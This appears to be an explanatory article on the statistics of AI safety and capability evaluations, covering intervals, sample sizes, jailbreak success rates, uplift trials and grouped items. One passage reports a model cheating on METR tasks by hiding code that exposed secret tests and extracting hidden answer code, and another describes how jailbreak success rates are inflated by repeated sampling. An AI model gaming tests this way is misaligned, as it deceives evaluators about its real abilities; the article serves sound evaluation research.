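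To estimate a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

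How precise a claim needs to be depends on its use. "At least 8.5 hours" is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model can often complete a day's work of this kind, but not for someone whose plans depend on whether the horizon is 20 hours or 50.

A wide range can also be compatible with a fairly firm conclusion about the level of risk. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR still concluded that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to automating AI research and escaping human control, because it had already judged that modest progress beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous and it saw no worrying changes in how OpenAI had built the model.

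An evaluator should sometimes make a less precise claim than the computed interval would allow. In November 2026, METR reported on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index of benchmarks showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The narrower interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index, which measures tasks that are easy to check, exaggerates real improvement, or that the earlier period was unusually slow.

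### The questions on the test, or all questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a percentage of correct answers can represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which those in the test might have come.

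Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different intervals. Suppose a model takes a test of 200 questions and always gets the same 160 right and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and running the test again would give the same result. But a different set of 200 questions might include more that the model gets wrong. For generalized accuracy, the 95% interval is 80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or ± 5.5 points. More runs on the same questions would not narrow this interval.

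Suppose instead that the model has an 80% chance of getting each question right. One run gives ± 5.5 points for both quantities, and ten runs per question give about ± 1.8. Real tests fall between these extremes, so how much repeating questions helps depends on where the variation comes from.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared three ways of computing the interval. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report* summarizes the work and shows the results for GPQA-Diamond. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method gave much wider intervals than necessary because it included variation from the choice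 of questions, even though the claim was only about the questions on the test. A method that used repeated runs to isolate the model's inconsistency on each question gave narrower intervals. For generalized accuracy, the simple method was valid, but repeated runs increased precision.

The method barely changed the estimates, but it did change which comparisons the data could support. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because one model can be better on the benchmark's questions while the choice of questions remains a plausible explanation for its lead.

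The third method, a generalized linear mixed model, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. In its simplest form, it assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the probability that a particular model answers a particular question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. It also assumes that difficulties follow a known type of distribution, usually a normal curve. All 22 models answer the same questions, so each model's results help to estimate the difficulties, and the evaluator has more information about each question than one model's answers could supply.

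The extra precision depends on those assumptions. If different questions are hard for different AI models, or if they all fail a cluster of faulty questions, the equation may fit the data poorly and the interval may be too narrow. NIST reports that the mixed model gives similar estimates with less uncertainty when it is well specified, and that evaluators can check some of its assumptions against the data.

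The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a table problem, but their success varied more from one problem to another. An evaluator who wants to generalise about table problems should therefore mainly write more of them, while repeated runs would be relatively more useful for the logic task.

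A safety evaluator usually needs generalized accuracy, since people who misuse a model won't restrict themselves to the requests on the test. But generalized accuracy only covers questions similar to those on the test. If the test contains only textbook questions about biology, even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy only measures how well the model answers textbook biology questions.

### How scoring can matter more than sampling

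In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code that exposed a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR chose to score such attempts.

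| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Under the standard rule, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom. Switching from that rule to the most generous one multiplies the estimate by at least 24. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

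If 40% of a model's attempts are honest successes and 20% are cheats, its success rate is 40% if the team counts cheats as failures, 60% if it counts them as successes and 50% if it leaves them out. Running more trials doesn't remove this difference, just as it doesn't remove an error that comes from the harness.

How to score cheating depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know how much software work the model can finish as instructed should count cheating as failure. For an upper bound on ability, that rule could make the estimate too low, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. If the concern is hacking, finding a flaw in the test environment is itself evidence of skill. An evaluator can publish all the versions of the score, as METR did, but should choose the main one before seeing the results.

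METR still made a claim about a level, saying it didn't believe the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the claim was firmer than the time-horizon estimate but less independent of OpenAI.

Other choices within the metric can also have large effects. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new testing software that January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low threshold. On the curve above, with b set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing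 so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 50% horizon is easier to estimate precisely, but a stricter threshold is more relevant to the many users who need to know how long a task they can safely hand over.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as equal progress would be misled, even if the uncertainty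 intervals were narrow.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Safety teams often test a model with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting it to comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which a jailbreak works. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these claims have no sound basis. They consider a comparison meaningful if the quantities that the rates are meant to measure are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

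The main example of incoherence is a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an older Meta model. The first attack searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and the second varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The original researchers reported success rates of 31% for the first and 89% for the second. But they generated only one response per request for the first attack, while for the second they generated 392 and kept the one most likely to count as a success. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

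Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller version of Llama 2. They repeated each request up to 50 times at a high randomness setting and got at least one harmful response for 83% of the requests. The best sophisticated attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent power may have come from repetition.

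A developer could reply that the best of 392 tries is a realistic measure because real attackers try again. That is a good reason to choose it as the estimand, but the team then has to give both attacks the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest using 392 of the 500 strings that the first attack produced as it ran.

A measurement can be invalid even when the estimands match. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. The set also had ten requests about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

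The judge that decides whether an attack worked, often another AI model, can also create a difference where none exists. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures for one system, against 90% and 30% for the other.

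If a team knows the two error rates, it can rearrange the formula and recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both systems then come out at 50%. To learn the error rates, the team needs people to check a sample of responses from each system. The correction also divides by 0.6 here, which makes the interval about two thirds wider before the team accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. The corrected result is more valid but somewhat less precise.

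The argument applies to red-teaming (adversarial testing) that produces numbers for comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that aims only to find examples of bad behaviour. A team can show that a weakness exists by finding one working attack, without measuring how often the attack succeeds.

### A relevant metric with a wide result

For biological weapons, what matters is whether AI helps people do dangerous things they couldn't otherwise do, which researchers call uplift. A direct way to measure uplift is a randomized trial, which randomly assigns who gets the AI.

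*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

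The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this evidence alone, AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between.

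The trial was too small for such rare successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A conventional calculation suggests that a trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

After seeing the data, they fitted a Bayesian model that pooled results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. For the three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling moved the estimate from below 1 to above it, and the top of the interval is now about 3.4 times the bottom instead of 11 times. As with NIST's mixed model, the gain in precision depends on assumptions, in this case about how similar the tasks are. The more widely quoted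 figure of 1.4 is for a "typical" task of this sort rather than completion of the sequence, and its interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes a doubling.

Counting partial progress gave a clearer pattern. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and the estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. Participants complete individual steps more often than whole sequences, so counting steps gives more information per participant, but a participant can get further without producing a virus.

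Even this trial tested only part of what causing the real harm would require. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the tasks separately rather than as one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Developers have also released much stronger models since, and a narrow interval for the 2025 models would not have shown how much the newer ones help.

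### Comparing the main types of evaluation

The table compares four common types of evaluation. The ratings are rough, since a badly run trial can be worse than a good multiple-choice test.

| Type | Certainty | Precision | Replicability | Closeness to the real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | High for claims about the questions, low for claims about danger | High, because each question is cheap | High if teams share questions and settings | Low: tests knowledge, not its use |
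| Agent tasks | Moderate, and dependent on how the team treats cheating | Moderate, but low near the limit of the tasks | Moderate, and sensitive to the harness | Moderate: tests action, usually in a tidy setting |
| Expert red-teaming | High that a weakness exists once someone finds it, low that none exists | Low as an estimate of a rate | Low, because the result depends on the experts and their time | Often high for deliberate misuse |
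| Human uplift trial | High that a clear difference is real, thanks to randomization | Low unless the trial is large | Low to moderate, because people and models change | Highest of the four, though still a simulation |

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models that do well on biology tests gave novices so little measurable help. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The participants also may not have used the models effectively; 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

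### Why the most repeatable metric may be the least valid

An evaluator makes a test repeatable by removing whatever varies, such as human users, open-ended goals and matters of judgement, but real harm often depends on these things. In an extreme example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a team could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Every laboratory would get the same score from the same responses, but the score would not measure safety.

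METR's tasks have a milder version of this problem. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria that software can check. METR acknowledges that most real work is messier, and that AI agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of using an algorithm. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of people who set the human times so small and biased, that we can learn almost nothing about AI's wider effects from the time horizons. That goes too far, because a consistent test can still show that one model is better than another at this kind of work. But Witkin's criticisms are a good reason not to treat the time horizon as the length of job an AI can take over.

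Data from real work support the warning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites such data as evidence that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. But part of the gap may arise because METR's human times are for people new to the project, who work more slowly than those who know it. Two hours of an OpenAI researcher's work could therefore count as a considerably longer task on METR's scale.

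Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's November 2026 results and say that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Other experts might have rated the designs more highly, so this result is harder to replicate than a score computed by software. But it bears more directly on whether AI can do AI research.

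Poor repeatability limits validity. If experts' ratings differ so much that a second panel would reverse the first panel's ranking, neither panel has measured much. In classical test theory, a test's reliability is its correlation with an equivalent repeat of itself, and its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of that reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate with real harm at no more than 0.7. Even a test with a reliability of 1 may not correlate with real harm at all.

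A cheap, repeatable test can still be valid for a narrower claim. If a dangerous task requires certain knowledge, a low score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, even with good elicitation, is evidence that the model can't do the task unaided. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, so the team needs agent tasks or a human trial to find out whether anyone can use that knowledge to cause harm.

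## Choosing the number of trials

Once a team has chosen its claim and metric, it has to decide how many trials to run. To estimate a single rate, it can solve the half-width formula for n. Comparing two rates takes a different calculation, because the team could report a difference that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Start with the smallest difference that matters

Before running any trials, the team sets the smallest difference it would act on, the confidence level (which limits false alarms) and the power (the chance of detecting that difference if it is real). It then calculates the number of trials from these three numbers and a rough guess at the rates being compared.

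Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new safeguard has halved a model's rate of harmful answers, from 1% to 0.5%. It runs n trials without the safeguard and n with it. The variances of independent results add, so the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of √((p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))/n). The developer will claim an improvement only if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which keeps false alarms to 5%. If the true difference were exactly at that limit, the observed one would fall short of it half the time. To detect the improvement 80% of the time, the true difference δ has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the limit. Writing z_α and z_β for the two multipliers, δ must equal (z_α + z_β) standard errors, and solving for n gives

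n = (z_α + z_β)² · (p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) / δ²

With δ = 0.005, this comes to 3,679 trials for each version. The test is one-sided, so it detects only an improvement. A two-sided test at 5% would also detect that the safeguard had made things worse, but its limit is 1.96 standard errors, so it requires about 4,670 trials for each version.

| Rates to tell apart | One-sided confidence | Power | Trials per version |
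|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 95% | 80% | 433 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 95% | 80% | 832 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 95% | 80% | 3,679 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 5,096 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 99% | 80% | 5,972 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 95% | 80% | about 27,600 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 95% | 80% | about 37,100 |

The number of trials needed depends far more on the size of the difference to be detected than on the confidence level or the power. Rarer events also need more trials. Detecting a halving takes about ten times as many trials when the starting rate is 0.1% as when it is 1%.

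Most public safety tests are too small for such comparisons. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight of them to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect it 23% of the time, and the largest of the eight, with 2,100 questions, would detect it 59% of the time. A developer that finds no significant difference between two models on AdvBench has therefore learned little about whether one is twice as safe as the other. Four of the eight tests had enough power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

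The usual settings, 5% false alarms and 80% power, come from fields where a false discovery is the worse mistake. A safety team checking whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one has more to fear from missing a real increase, which would happen 20% of the time with those settings. The team could accept 20% false alarms to get 95% power. It would still need 3,679 trials per model, because the formula uses only the sum of the two multipliers.

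### Miller's proposals

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at Anthropic, is the usual starting point for statistics on language-model tests. Miller aims to estimate what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy, which includes accuracy on questions beyond those on the test. Besides power calculations, he recommends asking each question several times, comparing models question by question, and widening the error bars when questions come in related groups.

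Suppose a team puts n items to a model and collects K answers to each. The variance of the average score is

variance = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here x is the model's long-run average score on an item, so Var(x) measures how much that average varies across items. E[σ²] is the variance between repeated answers to the same item, averaged over all items. Adding more answers per item shrinks only the second term, while adding more items shrinks both.

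In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. Even unlimited repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds.

Whether to repeat items depends on what they cost. If a team can afford 600 answers and has plenty of items, it should ask 600 different ones once each, for a standard error of 2.0 points in Miller's example. Asking 100 items six times each gives 3.3 points. But if experts have to write and check every item, repeats are a bargain. The standard survey-sampling result for the best number of answers per item is

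K = √( (cost of an item / cost of an answer) × (E[σ²] / Var(x)) )

If an item costs $50 to write and an answer costs $1 to run and grade, K is √(50 × 2), or 10. With $6,000, the team could ask 117 items once each, for a standard error of 4.6 points, or 100 items ten times each, for 3.2 points.

Teams sometimes reduce the variation between a model's answers to the same item by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Miller advises against this. In his example of a true/false test where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, a temperature of zero makes the model always succeed on items where that chance was above one half and always fail on those where it was below. Repeated answers to an item no longer vary, but the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. In another of his examples, the average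 score also shifts, from 67% to 75%. Lowering the temperature therefore means that the team measures a model that behaves differently from the one people will use.

Pairing often requires no extra trials. If two models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard, the team can average the per-question differences in score, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. The variance of the estimated difference falls by 2·Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where n is the number of questions and Cov is the covariance between the two models' average scores on each question. In Miller's example with continuous scores, no variation between repeated answers and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level takes 969 questions with pairing and about 1,450 without. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports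 that pairing can sometimes reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could, especially when repeated answers vary more than questions do.

For rare harms, pairing reduces the number of trials needed only if the two versions tend to fail on the same requests. In the comparison of 1% with 0.5%, the paired test needs about 1,230 trials per version instead of 3,679 in the best case, where the safeguard stops half of the harmful answers and causes no new ones.

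### When the normal curve gives the wrong answer

Miller's error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests of advanced abilities have only tens or hundreds of items. They simulated models whose true success rates they knew, gave them tests of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions, even less often. Bootstrapping, which estimates the scatter by resampling the observed answers, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

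Bowyer and colleagues do not name a sample size above which the normal formula is safe, because it depends on the test. A large number of trials can be misleading when the outcome is rare. In the earlier example of 12 harmful answers in 600 trials, the information about the rate comes mainly from those 12 answers.

The normal formula's one-sided 95% upper bound for this result is 2% + 1.645 × 0.57 points, or about 2.9%. The exact method, known as Clopper–Pearson, looks for the rate p at which a team would see 12 or fewer harmful answers only 5% of the time:

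Σ C(600, k) pᵏ (1−p)⁶⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from k = 0 to 12

The solution is about 3.2%. With a risk threshold of 3%, the model would pass under the normal formula but fail under the exact one.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate that is within z standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is calculated from that rate instead of the observed share. All three intervals have an upper bound of about 3.2% for 12 in 600. The next table shows how the non-Bayesian methods would perform if a model passed whenever its upper bound was below 3%.

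| Method | Most harmful answers in 600 that still pass | Chance that a model with a true rate of 3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 12 | 8.8% |
| Wilson | 11 | 5.2% |
| Exact | 10 | 2.9% |

The team intended to pass such a model no more than 5% of the time. The normal formula passes it nearly twice as often as that. The exact method passes it less than 5% of the time but fails more safe models, and Wilson's method comes closest to the intended rate. An evaluator who mainly fears false negatives could reasonably choose the exact method, despite the objection that its intervals are wider than necessary.

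Bowyer and colleagues only partly disagree with Miller. They accept that the normal formula works with thousands of independent items, but see no reason to use a formula that fails in small samples when their alternatives work in both small and large ones and take only a line or two of code.

### Related items

Trials are often not independent, because test authors reword one request several times or ask several questions about the same passage. A model that fails on one of these trials is more likely to fail on the others.

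Suppose 600 trials consist of 60 groups of m = 10 rewordings. Let σ² be the variance of one result and ρ the correlation between two results from the same group. The variance of a group's total is mσ² plus ρσ² for each of the m(m−1) ordered pairs within it, which is mσ²(1 + (m−1)ρ). If the results were independent, it would be mσ². The ratio between the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m−1)ρ

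Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 600 trials give about as much precision as 316 independent ones. The range around a rate of 2% widens from ± 1.1 points to ± 1.5 points. Adding rewordings to the same 60 groups cannot raise the effective sample size above the number of groups divided by ρ, which is 600 here.

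Repeated answers to one item also form a group, with ρ equal to Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²]). Substituting this into the design effect gives Miller's variance formula again.

The correction can be large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, with and without allowing for groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the grouped standard error was three times the simple one, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the grouped error was only 10% larger.

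A team therefore needs a rough estimate of ρ to plan its trials. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ on two benchmarks. On GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school maths problem from a template, ρ was about 0.74 for a small maths model. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects, ρ was about 0.037 for a typical AI system.

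For the maths problems, Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and recorded how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were about as wide in both cases, so in the second they contained the true score only about half the time. With ρ this high, going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%, so a team in that position would do better to add new templates.

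The loss of precision was smaller for the programming tasks. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark, but choosing projects this way also biased the score by 3 to 4 points.

Qiu also tested whether earlier results can predict the loss of precision. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict it well for a typical new one. The basic design effect needed the standard correction for sampling from a small pool, because the tests used a large share of the available templates or projects. With the correction, most predictions were within a few percent. But ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark and varied about tenfold between systems, so a team should re-estimate it from its own results.

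Adjusting the error bars after the test is difficult when there are few groups. When Qiu resampled whole groups, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never with a single software project, because one project contains no information about how much projects differ. In simulations of grouped questions by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's grouped error bars were also too narrow in small samples, while a Bayesian model of the groups worked. Putting the effective sample size into the exact formula doesn't solve the problem either because, as Kaur points out, the effective sample size is usually a fraction and only approximates the effect on the variance. She recommends reporting the exact interval on the actual counts next to one from a beta-binomial model, which allows the rate to differ between groups.

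Deciding what counts as a trial requires the same care. In expert red-teaming, each attempt builds on the last, so Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred prompts as one trial. She also describes a test of Claude 2, an early model, in which Anthropic took five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts that do so is 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual answers, so the rate per answer also matters, but nobody can calculate it because the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

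### When each trial is expensive

A team may be able to run only a handful of trials of the most realistic tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

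The success rate appears to have doubled, but the exact 95% intervals are very wide: about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second. Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so it's better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test takes the 9 successes in 20 attempts as given and asks how they would fall if both checkpoints were equally capable. The probability of exactly 3 and 6 is

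C(10, 3) × C(10, 6) / C(20, 9) = 0.15

Adding the probabilities of the more lopsided splits in the same direction gives 0.185, and counting both directions gives p = 0.37, so chance alone could easily produce such a gap. To detect a real rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level, AISI would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint by the normal approximation, and a few more with the exact test.

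Other evidence also suggests that the newer checkpoint is stronger. It completed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never completed it. But if the earlier checkpoint had also made ten attempts, the p-value for that comparison would be 0.21. The small number of attempts matters less for AISI's claim that the model can attack a weakly defended network on its own, because one genuine success supports it.

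As in the biology trial with novices, counting partial progress gives more information per attempt. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But an attempt that gets stuck early also misses the later steps, so 10 attempts at 32 steps give much less information than 320 independent trials would.

A team can also spend its money on longer attempts instead of more attempts. For three older models, AISI ran 15 attempts of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 of up to 100 million. Longer attempts better show the most a model can do, and AISI found that performance kept rising up to the token limit. But running fewer attempts makes the estimated success rate less precise. For example, 2 successes in 5 would give an exact interval from 5% to 85%. A few long attempts are probably better for showing that a dangerous ability exists, while more attempts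 at a fixed length are usually more useful for comparing two models.

Extra attempts don't help when there are too few tasks. AISI has a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded at all six on every attempt, so running them again would reveal almost nothing about how it would do on another task of that length.

Teams can sometimes reduce the work of adding trials by generating tasks automatically. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this for computer-network repairs and similar jobs, and checks the results with a simulator. With fewer than 200 tasks, the confidence intervals of different AI agents overlapped by as much as 85%. With more than 4,000, they no longer overlapped. The agents used models that are now old, but the method doesn't depend on that. Tasks from one generator may still resemble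 one another as closely as Qiu's maths problems did, in which case 4,000 of them would provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent tasks.

### Stopping early

Teams sometimes save on expensive trials by checking the results along the way and stopping once they are significant. This makes false positives more likely, because each check is another chance for a significant result to arise by luck. If two models are equally safe and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the trials, it will find one at some point about 14% of the time. With twenty evenly spaced checks, the figure is about 25%.

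A team that plans to check its results five times can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by raising the limit for significance from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors at every check. If it doesn't want to fix the number of checks, it can use a confidence sequence, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes. This is a series of intervals, one after each trial, constructed so that in 95% of evaluations every interval contains the true value. The team can then stop whenever it likes, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one with the same number of trials. *CELEUS* (2026) extends the approach to tests that select the most informative items as they run.

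*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on the Bayesian principle that a conclusion depends only on the data and the prior beliefs, not on why the team stopped testing. This principle is valid within Bayesian statistics, but it doesn't limit how often a team makes mistakes in the long run. If evaluators keep testing borderline models until the results support release, they will release too many. A safer rule is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, wherever its centre lies.

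That approach also assumes that the model doesn't change during the test and that the items come in random order. If the easy requests come first, stopping early will make the model look safer than it is. Inspect, AISI's widely used evaluation software, can shuffle the items but doesn't by default.

In a safety test, stopping early because a model has done badly is less worrying than stopping early because it has done well. Stopping on bad results increases false alarms and exaggerates the harm rate, but it doesn't help a dangerous model pass. A team could therefore decide in advance that it may fail a model early but must run the full number of trials before passing one.

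### Many tests at once

A developer may test a new model against its predecessor in twenty areas, such as cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm. If the risk is the same in every area and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the twenty tests then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and z rises from 1.96 to 3.02, which makes every interval about 50% wider. Returning to the original width takes 2.4 times as many trials. In the two-sided comparison of 1% with 0.5%, keeping the power at 80% takes about 8,900 trials per version instead of 4,670.

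The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, and four models already make six pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports a 26% chance of at least one false alarm across six independent tests, but about 19% in a simulation of these six pairs. The simulated rate is lower because the pairs share models and questions, so their errors tend to occur together. The Bonferroni correction still limits false alarms in this case but is stricter than necessary.

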